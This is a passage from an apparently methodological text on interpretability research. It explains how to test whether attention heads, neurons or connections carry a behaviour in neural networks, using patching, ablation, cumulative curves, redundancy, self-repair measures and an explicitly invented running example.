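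Patching and ablation can also give conflicting results in real models. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The attention they examined has 18 layers with three heads each, numbered 0, 1 and 2. On a simple multiplication task, the largest patching effects for the three head numbers were similar, at 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations. Their largest ablation effects were 0.015, 0.016 and 0.076. All three heads would seem equally important if only patching were reported, but only head 2 would stand out under ablation.

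The paper groups heads by number across layers. For head number 2, the largest ablation effect is in layer 0 and the largest patching effect is in layer 6. These are separate heads with different weights, so a single row for "head 2" would combine passes from two different components. A table for this model needs 54 rows, one for each head in each layer.

The same study shows why each cell should include the effect's sign. On a harder task, the largest patching effects for head numbers 1 and 2 were −25.5% and −18.5% of the gap between clean and corrupted runs, meaning that copying in the clean activation moved the prediction further from the clean one. Without the minus signs, these effects would look stronger than head number 0's effect of 13.2%, which moved the prediction closer to the clean one.

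### Strict and loose tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Claudia Shi and colleagues, was an early attempt to apply formal tests to circuits, and it covers six of them. Two are in transformers whose weights researchers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuits are known. Researchers found the other four in trained models. Those four continue repeated sequences (induction), complete sentences with a name, choose a later year than the one given (greater-than) and fill in the documentation of a Python function (docstring).

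The strict tests turn the paper's three criteria for a circuit into exact conditions:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The tolerance is ten percentage points either side of 50%.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: the circuit should have no unnecessary edges. An edge counts as unnecessary if removing it matters no more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

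A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data do not reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample helps it pass. Suppose a circuit truly outperforms the model on only 30% of prompts, well outside the tolerance. It would still pass the equivalence test about 85% of the time with 10 prompts, but only about 10% of the time with 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the two tests miss a real problem. (The minimality test also counts a failure to reject as a pass, but it draws at least 1,000 random edges for comparison.)

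| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The table follows the paper's text and appendix, which treat a tick as a pass. The caption of the original results table defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would reverse the verdicts. Writing each result in words would have prevented this confusion.

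The induction circuit passed the independence test (p = 0.669), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the data contained only 40 sequences. The measured dependence rounds to 0.001 for the induction, docstring and name-completion circuits, yet only induction passed. Differences between the tasks make these values hard to compare, but the small sample may well have helped induction pass.

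Shi and colleagues also ran looser tests, which compare each circuit with 100 random ones. The name-completion and greater-than circuits failed every strict test but reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size built from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could use any edge in the model, including the circuit's own, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage. The name-completion circuit is therefore imperfect rather than arbitrary, even though it failed all three strict tests and can lose about 20% of its edges with little effect.

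But the looser tests may be too easy. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100, so the test can't help anyone choose between the circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the tests by Shi and colleagues the closest existing example of the practice it recommends, but argues for tougher comparisons. One such comparison runs the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. Several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks, so a component that passes in the trained model should also stand out from what the method finds in the random one.

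Other work addresses problems with the strict tests. Asiaee's certification rule requires evidence that a circuit passes, so a small sample leads to "not certified" instead of a pass. The rule also stays valid if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when the results look good enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that minimality has several grades. Removing any single edge may break a circuit even though removing several together does not, so testing one edge at a time can miss unnecessary parts.

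### Four kinds of evidence for attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, reports a search that closely resembles the running example. It covers three language models with 7–8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. A head needs four kinds of evidence to count as carrying the computation that a question asks for:

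- Necessity: ablating the head damages answers to one kind of question more than answers to the others.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can read the requested task from the head's activation.
- Repair: after ablation, restoring the head's activation on the prompt's tokens undoes at least 70% of the damage.
- Transfer: copying the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation changes the answer accordingly.

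The paper's main table has nine rows, some for single heads and some for sets of five. In eight rows, the heads pass the tests for necessity, decodability and repair but fail the transfer test. No tested head passes all four tests, but the full transfer test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, so the search was far from exhaustive.

One of the eight is a head in Qwen's first layer that matters for questions about clock times. Restoring its activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage. Copying its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying from a question that asked for the same computation as the target raised it more, by 1.338, so the head was carrying over something general about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add.

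The ninth row is a Qwen head that matters for arithmetic. It fails the repair test because the model relies on it while producing the answer, so restoring it on the prompt repairs only 2% of the damage. Counting passes would rank it below the clock-time head, even though the repair test measures when the model uses a head rather than how important the head is. A decodability pass also adds little to a count, because random heads from the same layers separated the question types at least as well as the chosen heads did.

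Components also failed the transfer test in different ways. One Mistral head changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001, a Llama head lowered it by 0.21, and several others raised it, but no more than the controls did. Most of these results have no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell bounded failures from inconclusive ones.

A later experiment in the same paper does separate them. Quirke took a direction that distinguishes addition from subtraction in two-step calculations and added it to Qwen's residual stream. The model never switched to the other operation's answer in 32 trials from addition to subtraction or in 32 trials the other way. The 95% upper limit on the switching rate is 10.9%, below the 30% effect that Quirke had set in advance as the target, so this is a bounded fail. The evidence is weaker for one form of calculation when switching one way, because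 the intervention hardly changed the output there. The same experiment on Llama failed its checks before the intervention, and Quirke treats it as invalid.

Positive controls show that the transfer method can work in some settings. Adding a direction known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% on prompts that left the task unspecified. But it never overrode a prompt that explicitly specified the opposite task, which is much closer to what the transfer test requires. Quirke trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. In one copy, a compact internal state controlled the choice of operation, and the intervention changed that choice in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two copies never formed such a state, so they can't show whether the method would have detected one.

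None of these controls tests whether the method can detect an instruction carried by an attention head in a full-sized model when the prompt asks for something else, so Quirke does not conclude that transferable heads are absent. The heads failed to transfer under particular interventions, and it is unknown how likely those interventions were to detect a transferable head.

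## Measuring how many components share a behaviour

If no single head passes, that is only weak evidence that the behaviour is distributed, meaning that many heads carry it jointly and each has a small share. Researchers often draw this conclusion, but redundant heads, noisy tests or a mechanism outside the heads can produce the same result. To support the claim, the team has to show that a group of heads matters even though its members did not pass when tested alone.

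### Removing heads together

The team ranks the 144 heads by their individual effects on one set of prompts. On a second set, it removes the $k$ highest-ranked heads together and measures how far the score falls. Plotting this drop against $k$ gives a cumulative ablation curve. The team needs the second set because some heads rank highly by chance, and these chance effects add up across 20 heads.

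In this experiment, the team replaces each head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. If both prompts end in the same token, replacing all 144 heads at every position reproduces the corrupted score exactly, so the curve must end at 4.0 logits. The team can use this endpoint to check the code without extra work. Replacing the outputs with their average over clean and corrupted prompts would not provide this check.

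The results below are invented and are given in logits. Each random set has the same number of heads in each layer as the top $k$ but contains none of the top $k$ heads. Above 20 heads, some layers have too few other heads to draw from.

| Heads removed | Damage from the top $k$ | Average damage from random sets | Damage from the top $k$ on the control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
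| 10 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 28 | 3.2 | not possible | 0.8 |
| 40 | 3.5 | not possible | 1.1 |

The top 20 heads remove 2.9 of the 4.0 logits, while 20 random heads remove 0.3. None of 200 random draws removed more than 0.8 logits, which gives p = 0.005. Researchers should fix the main value of $k$ in advance, as they would a threshold.

A behaviour spread evenly across all heads would fail the comparison with random sets. If all 144 heads contributed equally, any 20 would account for about 0.56 logits, so the top 20 would do no better than a random set. The control task helps distinguish this case from general damage to the model, which should appear on both tasks.

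The control task also identifies heads that the model needs for every task. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found a head in the second layer whose removal cut accuracy by 81 percentage points on mathematics and by 38 points on general language benchmarks. Without this head, the model gave extremely low probabilities to every option in multiple-choice questions. The study excluded such "universal heads" from its lists.

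The shape of the curve also indicates how the behaviour is divided among heads. With a compact mechanism, the curve rises steeply and then levels off. In the same Llama model, removing two heads cut accuracy on school mathematics problems by 35 points, most of the 40.6 points lost by removing five. If 40 heads contributed equally, the curve would rise in a straight line until all 40 were removed. A curve that stays flat and then jumps suggests heads that compensate for one another's removal. The invented curve rises steadily and bends gradually, which fits a few dozen heads contributing unequally.

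Removing a different 20 heads might do even more damage, since heads with backups have small single effects and rank low. The curve therefore gives an upper limit on how many heads must be removed to do a given amount of damage. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared two searches in five language models. One scored heads individually, while the other built up a group by adding, at each step, the head whose removal did the most further damage. In every model the two sets shared only three to five heads, yet removing either set did equal damage. A list of the top 20 is one damaging set among several, so the team shouldn't present it as the members of the mechanism.

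### Supplying the same heads to another run

The reverse experiment copies the clean activations of the top $k$ heads into the corrupted run. In the running example, the top 20 restore 2.4 of the 4.0 logits and random sets restore 0.2. If the heads' effects added up, the top 20 would restore the same 2.9 logits that removing them took away, so the heads must partly depend on one another.

*Characterize Then Distill* carried out both experiments on Qwen3-14B, a language model with 1,600 heads. The model reads a hospital note and writes diagnosis codes, and the first letter of each code indicates a broad area of medicine. The behaviour score is how strongly the model prefers the letter it wrote to the other letters. For the reverse experiment, the study ran the model on another patient's note, where it had written a different letter, and supplied heads' outputs from the first note. It scaled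 the result as

$$\text{recovery}(S) = \frac{M_S - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{all}} - M_{\text{other}}}$$

where $M_{\text{other}}$ is the score on the other note, $M_S$ the score after supplying the heads in set $S$, and $M_{\text{all}}$ the score after supplying all 1,600. The last of these matched the original score on every event to within measurement noise, which confirmed that the code worked.

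| Number of heads | Preference removed, top heads | Preference removed, random heads | Recovery, top heads | Recovery, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| 8 | 62% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| 16 | 88% | 2% | 76% | 2% |
| 40 | 124% | 4% | 86% | 4% |
| 100 | 160% | 9% | 96% | 9% |

A value above 100% means the model now prefers a different letter. The paper concludes that the set is "neither three heads nor diffuse". The table supports this, since three heads have little effect and eight, or 0.5% of the total, account for most of it.

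The study ranked and tested the heads on the same notes, which usually inflates the results. The bias is probably small here, because when the study divided the patients into random halves and ranked the heads separately on each, the two lists of 40 typically shared 38 heads. The random sets matched the top sets only in number of heads. None of the top 40 heads is in the first 12 layers, so random sets matched by layer would have been a tougher comparison.

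As another control, the study tested the heads that most opposed the model's choice. Removing eight of them strengthened the preference, as expected. But removing 40 eliminated 89% of it, apparently because a set that large includes heads with big general effects. Supplying those 40 to another note gave a recovery of −30%, meaning that they pushed the model further from the original letter. With 40 heads, ablation alone would have made the opposing heads look nearly as important as the supporting ones, but the reverse experiment clearly distinguished the two groups.

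### Why isolating a set is a poor test of sufficiency

*Characterize Then Distill* began by testing sufficiency through isolation, which means keeping the top heads and ablating all the others, with a separate ranking for each note. At every size from 3 to 100 heads, the preference reversed to about −0.6 times its original value. Taken alone, this result suggests that even 100 heads are far too few and that the behaviour is spread very widely, but supplying the top 100 from the same rankings to another note recovered 89% of the preference.

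This happens because isolating 40 heads means ablating the other 1,560, which removes the heads that promote other letters but also much of the residual stream that every later layer needs as input. Isolation tests whether a set of heads works without the rest of the model, so it suits claims about a self-contained circuit but is a poor way to find out how many heads share a behaviour. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* reports a similar result from preliminary experiments, where models that kept only their task-specific heads performed badly, although removing five of those heads greatly reduced performance.

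Supplying heads to another run also has limits. The rest of that run still contributes, and in Qwen3-14B the researchers intervened only at the token where the model chose the letter. For 36% of the letters, they could already elicit the right one from the model's preceding reasoning, typically seven tokens earlier, by forcing it to name a code. Only nine of the 40 heads that mattered most at that earlier point were also among the top 40 at the letter itself. A count of heads at one position can therefore miss heads that mattered earlier.

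### Two summaries, and why noise looks distributed

Most readers won't remember a whole curve, so reports often reduce it to a single number, such as the smallest $k$ that accounts for 80% of the effect. In the running example, 80% is 3.2 logits, and reaching it takes 28 of the 144 heads.

Another is the effective number of heads, which uses only the single-head effects $\theta_h$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_h |\theta_h|\right)^2}{\sum_h \theta_h^2}$$

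The effective number of heads is the square of the summed effect sizes divided by the sum of their squares. This is how many equal effects would be as concentrated as the measured ones. If 40 heads have effects of 0.1 logits and the rest have none, the result is 4.0² / 0.4 = 40. If one head has an effect of 2.0 logits and 20 heads have effects of 0.1, the result is 4.0² / 4.2 ≈ 3.8, because squaring gives the large effect much more weight.

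It works well for true effects but badly for noisy estimates. Suppose no head has any effect, and the 144 estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their average absolute size is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and their average square is $\sigma^2$, so

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\left(144\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)^2}{144\,\sigma^2} = 144 \times \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 92$$

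Pure noise therefore looks like a behaviour shared by 92 heads. More prompts don't help in this case, because $\sigma$ cancels. Noise also distorts the number when there are real effects, as these approximate results for estimates with a standard error of 0.06 show:

| True effects | True effective number | Effective number from noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No head has an effect | undefined | 92 |
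| One head supplies 2.0 logits | 1 | 17 |
| 20 heads supply 0.15 logits each | 20 | 83 |
| 40 heads supply 0.1 logits each | 40 | 90 |

A team that found an effective number of 85 could hardly tell these last two cases from no effect. Using nine times as many prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.02, but the effective number in the case with 20 heads would still be about 49. Counting the heads that make up 80% of the summed absolute effects has the same weakness, because pure noise gives a count of about 73 of the 144 heads.

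The cumulative ablation curve avoids this problem. A ranking based only on noise selects heads at random, so ablating those heads on new prompts does no more damage than ablating the random sets. The team should therefore lead with the curve and the $k$ read from it. If it also reports an effective number, it should give the value that noise alone would produce.

*Characterize Then Distill* set a noise floor of 0.004 nats by comparing two halves of its measurements at positions where the model had nothing to decide. For the first letter of a code, 289 heads had effects above the floor, and 92 of them carried 80% of the total. (It is a coincidence that this matches the 92 for pure noise.)

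Even within this model, the number of heads needed to reach 80% depends on how it is measured. Summing the single-head effects gives 92 heads, while the reverse experiment gives between 16 and 40, and removal gives between 8 and 16. The study also weighted the top 40 heads with a formula that greatly magnifies differences, which gave one head 74% of the weight. The same measurements can therefore be summarised as close to one head or nearly a hundred, so a number is of little use without its definition.

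Pooling prompts can raise the count further, because different prompts may use different heads. The median number of heads that carried 80% was 64 for individual notes, compared with 92 when the notes were pooled, though the study measured individual notes slightly differently.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported a similar intermediate result in *Forbidden Facts*. They asked Llama-2 chat models to complete factual statements but forbade the correct answer. They divided a model into more than 1,000 components and found that about 35 together were enough to suppress the answer reliably. These 35 worked in different ways, and many used faulty rules of thumb. A group of components can therefore account for a behaviour without forming one simple mechanism.

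### Inferring a distributed mechanism from weak heads

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the main object in a picture. To ablate a head, they replaced the picture information available to it with averages from 100 other pictures. In 80% of cases, none of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit. They first took this as a sign that many heads share the task, which is the inference this section warns against.

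If the heads' effects add up and each head contributes at most 5% of the total, at least 20 heads must be involved. Otherwise, two heads that can each take over for the other could produce the same result. Kim and colleagues mention this possibility, which is why they went on to test groups of heads.

For each picture, they removed a random 75% of the heads and recorded the logit, then repeated this with 10,000 different random selections. They fitted a linear model in which each head that remained added a fixed amount:

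$$\hat M(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The fitted model explained 82% of the variance in results for held-out selections of heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and at least 77% in each of the ten models tested. This is much better evidence for sharing than the weak effects of ablating single heads, because many heads had positive coefficients and the coefficients predicted the effects of ablating whole groups.

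Kim and colleagues then counted how many top-ranked heads they had to keep, with all others ablated, to retain 80% of the logit. They also counted how many they had to remove from the intact model to reduce the logit to 20%. The second count was much larger, and the gap tended to grow with model size. If the heads' contributions simply added up, the two counts would be the same, because removing heads that contribute 80% of the logit would leave 20%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models contain redundant heads. The linear model therefore describes the heavily ablated networks it was fitted on better than a nearly intact one, and "many heads, each with a small share" is an incomplete description of the behaviour.

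Some heads mattered for almost all pictures, while others mattered only for certain kinds of object. The method is also slow, taking about 0.8 hours per picture on a graphics processor, or about 160 hours for 200 pictures.

### Finding a few important heads with random removals

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* needs far fewer runs because it assumes that only a few heads matter. It removes random groups of heads, records the model's accuracy $y$ for each of $m$ groups, and solves

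$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2m}\left\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\right\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The matrix $\Phi$ records which heads each run removed, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads removed, and $x$ holds the change in accuracy from removing each head. The last term penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Like the linear model above, the method assumes that effects are roughly additive.

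According to the theory of compressed sensing, finding $k$ important heads among $N$ takes a number of runs proportional to $k \log(N/k)$. With 1,024 heads, this expression is about 27 for five important heads and 233 for 100. The method therefore needs the fewest runs when the behaviour depends on few heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 100 runs were enough to find five heads whose removal cut accuracy on the mathematics problems by 48 points. A search that tested every remaining head at each step found heads whose removal cut accuracy by 55 points, but it took 5,120 runs.

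The penalty makes short lists more likely, so a short list from this method is not evidence that few heads matter. If 40 heads had equal shares, the method might select a few of them almost arbitrarily. Evidence that few heads matter comes from removing the selected heads and measuring the damage on the full benchmark. Even then, the exact list is uncertain. With 100 runs, the method found on average only one of the two most important heads identified by testing each head individually, though removing the five heads it selected still did severe damage.

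In the same study, no search method found a small set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal caused a large drop in accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. In two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the drop in accuracy on the same questions. Removing them also lowered scores on a general knowledge test with the same multiple-choice format, so they probably handle the format rather than the hazardous knowledge. The failed search in the larger model does not show that the knowledge is spread over many heads.

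### When the top-ranked parts do not form a circuit

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested groups of connections in flyvis, a network that simulates the fruit fly's visual system and estimates how things move across the field of view. Its wiring is taken from maps of real fly brains. Flyvis has 604 connections, each between two cell types, which is few enough to ablate every one individually. Dhawan could therefore rank the connections by the measured effect of ablating each one, instead of using an approximation.

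The group test kept a set of connections and zeroed the rest. A set passed if it reproduced the full model's output on at least six of eight short clips of moving patterns. In ten trained models, a search that added one connection at a time never found a passing set within 60 connections. Adding connections from the top of a ranking by their individual effects took a median of 320 to pass. Using a ranking from edge attribution patching took all 604.

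This shows that the strongest single connections do not form a compact circuit that works alone, but it doesn't show that 320 connections share the behaviour. The test is a form of isolation, so it also fails if the set lacks an unbroken path from the light-sensing cells to the output, and a connection may be essential to such a path without ranking highly. The search also added connections in only one order in each model and stopped at 60.

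The replacement value could instead make the circuit look tiny. When Dhawan replaced each removed connection's current with its average on the same clip, the search passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, down from hundreds. Only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The others passed because the averages carried information about the clip, so the removed connections were still supplying the answer. A team that reports a small sufficient set should therefore check that its replacement values contain nothing specific to the input under test.

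### The count depends on the unit

Dhawan also searched flyvis by cell type, using a different criterion, which was that most of the eight kinds of motion-sensing cell keep their preferred directions. In six of ten models, the search met this criterion after adding four to nine types to a core of 21. In one of those models, the four added types brought in 101 connections, and Dhawan could remove all but 13 of them and still meet the criterion. The size of the addition therefore depends on whether it is counted in types (four) or connections (101 before pruning, 13 after). Dhawan points out that the smaller number of types doesn't make the description more compact, because silencing one type switches off many connections at once.

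The same problem arises with heads and neurons. Kadir and colleagues gave models a record containing a website and its network address, and asked for one of the two. They kept heads that passed tests of ablation, patching and specificity, then trained a classifier on the heads' activations to detect this kind of request. They trained another on a single "neuron", their term for one number in a head's output. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (chance is 0.5). The last column uses records from a different source.

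| Model | Selected heads | Classifier on heads | Classifier on the best neuron | Same neuron, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.463 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.422 |

In Qwen3-8B, one head out of 1,152 was enough for near-perfect detection, but its best neuron was hardly better than random neurons from the same head, which averaged 0.633. A researcher who tested only single neurons might have concluded that the information was distributed, when testing heads would have located it in one place. In Qwen3.5-4B, a single neuron matched all nine selected heads on the original data but fell almost to chance on the new source, where the classifiers that used whole heads kept an AUC of at least 0.971.

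These scores measure how well a classifier can read the activations, not how much of the behaviour the model loses when someone removes a head or neuron. Kadir and colleagues ranked the neurons by ablation, and the neuron whose removal does the most damage need not be the easiest to read. They acknowledge that their experiments don't directly show how the information is spread within a head. Only one head in Qwen3-8B passed all their filters, but other heads may also contribute.

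A behaviour spread over many heads can still depend on only a few directions in the residual stream. Suppose the 40 heads that contribute 0.1 logits each all write along the same direction. The team could then restore all 4.0 logits with a single intervention after the last of these heads, copying only the stream's value along that direction from the clean run into the corrupted one.

Leaving normalisation aside, the model computes the difference between two logits from a single direction after the last layer, so restoring that direction always restores the whole effect, whatever the heads did. Finding it is therefore not evidence of a compact mechanism. A direction in an earlier layer is more informative if it works on new prompts and restores much more of the effect than random directions do. It would show that many heads contribute to a single signal that later layers use. The team in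 the running example has tested only heads, so it can say that a few dozen of them share much of the behaviour, but not that the model has no compact representation of it.

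## Redundant components and self-repair

When two heads can replace each other, ablating either one alone may have almost no effect, as with heads B and C in the running example. The first estimate of head B's effect was 0.14 logits, with an equally large standard error. On 400 fresh prompts, ablating head B lowers the behaviour score by 0.05 logits and ablating head C lowers it by 0.04, but ablating both lowers it by 0.90. The pair therefore passes the threshold of 0.40, although neither head does alone.

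### The interaction of two components

The interaction of two components is their joint effect minus the two single effects:

$$I(B, C) = s(B, C) - s(B) - s(C) = 0.90 - 0.05 - 0.04 = 0.81$$

If the interaction is zero, the two heads' effects add up. If it is positive, each head matters more once the other is gone. It can also be negative, as when a behaviour needs both heads and removing either one destroys all 4.0 logits. Removing both can't do any more damage, so the interaction is 4.0 − 4.0 − 4.0 = −4.0.

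An interaction needs its own standard error. To get it, the team computes the interaction on each prompt and treats the results like any other paired effect. If the standard error here is 0.10, the 90% interval runs from 0.65 to 0.97, so noise does not explain the extra damage.

### Direct effects and the gap that measures self-repair

A head can influence the answer by two routes. It adds an amount straight to the logits, and later components also read its output and act on it. The direct effect covers only the first route. To measure it, researchers replace the head's output while freezing every later component, and the final rescaling step, at their values from the normal run. The head's total effect covers both routes and is the same thing as its ablation effect. (The 4.0 logits between the clean and corrupted prompts are also called a total effect, but that is a different quantity, so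 "ablation effect" is the safer name for a head.)

$$\text{direct effect} = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{head replaced, later parts frozen})$$

$$\text{ablation effect} = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{head replaced, later parts free to change})$$

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{ablation effect}$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

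The gap is a net figure, though, because a head may also help later heads, and ablating it removes that help, which makes the ablation effect larger. If ablation removes 0.3 logits of this help and later components repair 0.3, the gap is zero despite the repair. A head that writes nothing useful to the logits itself has no direct effect to repair, so this measurement can't rule out that the head matters.

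Redundancy doesn't require self-repair either. If a later component needs the right name from only one of two heads, the second head's output can stay the same when the first is ablated. If head C is in a later layer than head B, the team can test whether head C is compensating by ablating head B while freezing head C at its normal output. If the score now falls sharply, head C had been changing its output to compensate. If the score still hardly moves, head C's normal output was enough, or some other component compensated.

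### Self-repair in language models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration of self-repair after the loss of a whole attention layer. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected this ablation to do at least as much damage as removing the layer's direct effect on the answer, because it can also disrupt later layers, but on most prompts and in most layers it did less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the reason the model coped with the loss.

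Later MLPs responded too. Some had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was removed. This looks like self-repair in the measurements but is a different mechanism. *The Hydra Effect* uses a toy model to distinguish the two. A first component outputs $u$, and a second component adds its own output. In the erasure version, the second component cancels whatever the first outputs, so the total is zero with or without the first component. In the self-repair version, the second component outputs zero while the first is intact and $u$ when it is missing, so the total is $u$ either way. Removing the first component therefore doesn't change the total in either version. The table gives the results of the remaining ablations for $u = 1$.

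| Version | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The interaction is the same in both rows, so a large interaction alone does not show that one component backs up another. The joint effect distinguishes the two rows. Heads B and C have a joint effect of 0.90, which fits a backup but not pure cancellation. A report should therefore give all three effects beside any interaction.

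Rushing and Nanda moved from layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text, measuring every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and very uneven. A model could compensate fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head.

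Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step rather than from backup heads. This step divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the step scales up everything left in it, including the other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the rescaling amplified the remaining logits on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with output from another text, and on every token when it was replaced with zeros. They suggest either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, and both are easy enough to try before looking for a backup head.

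They also argue that imperfect repair is less of a threat to circuit searches than it seems. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if repair hides a good part of their effects. This argument is reasonable when a search finds something, but much weaker when no component passes, because many heads may then be close to the threshold and repair can easily determine which side they fall on.

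Not every transformer repairs itself to the same degree. In 2026, researchers tested four models that make predictions from tables of data for layer-wise self-repair, using 15 classification datasets. Ablating a layer often changed little, but the layer's direct effect was usually small too. Depending on the model, 16–78% of the results fitted redundancy without repair, and only 0–11% fitted repair. A layer with neither effect might also be idle, so the results that fitted redundancy are weak evidence for it. They do show that a small ablation effect is no reason to assume self-repair.

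### Looking for backups after removing the main heads

A backup head that stays quiet in the normal run looks like a head that does nothing. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for it by removing a set $S$ of main heads first, then measuring how much each remaining head's ablation effect has grown. For head $u$, their CoAx score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \varnothing)$$

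Here $\mathcal{E}(u \mid S)$ is the size of the change from ablating $u$ when $S$ has already been removed. For each prompt, the method computes the variance of the logit changes across all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's normal probabilities for those tokens. It then averages over prompts, and no step requires knowing the correct token.

CoAx was tested on GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a sentence with a name, where earlier work had identified three main heads and eight backups. The intact model prefers the right name by 2.53 logits. Ablating the three main heads lowers this preference by only 0.22, and ablating the backups found by CoAx as well lowers it by 1.76. Ablating random heads instead of those backups, along with the main heads, lowers it by an average of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

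The main comparison measures how well each score ranks the backups above the other heads, using ROC-AUC (also called AUROC), where chance is 0.5. Ranking heads by single ablation scored 0.33, and CoAx scored 0.91. The best of the other causal scores reached 0.82 without being given the three main heads, which CoAx was given. When CoAx's starting set had to be found by the method itself, it scored only 0.60. A much simpler score, based on which heads are active at the same time as the main heads, reached 0.92 on this circuit but did badly on another.

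The CoAx score is a variance, so it doesn't distinguish heads that help from heads that hurt. Of the ten highest-ranked heads, four were known backups. With the main heads gone, ablating one of those four lowered the model's score by 0.21 logits on average, while ablating one of the other six raised it by 0.12. The most convincing evidence of repair comes from a separate experiment, in which Gong and colleagues ablated the main heads but froze the backups at their normal, weak outputs. This removed 55% of the self-repair, while freezing random heads removed none.

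The need for a starting set is a problem for a team whose search has found no main heads. The team could start from heads with a large direct effect and a small ablation effect, or from heads like head A that restore the behaviour when patched in. A rough starting set may be good enough. Gong and colleagues also started from the top three heads of an automatic method. Ablating those three did 1.28 logits of damage. Ablating four more heads chosen by CoAx raised the damage to 3.11, compared with 1.69 for four random heads. CoAx did much less well on GPT-2's greater-than circuit, which relies mostly on MLPs. A scan that finds no backups is therefore evidence only about the units it covered.

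### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

When a group of neurons is small enough, researchers can test every combination instead of guessing which ones matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each selected group of twelve neurons.

The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. The score was the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer, and the answer counted as flipped when the score became negative.

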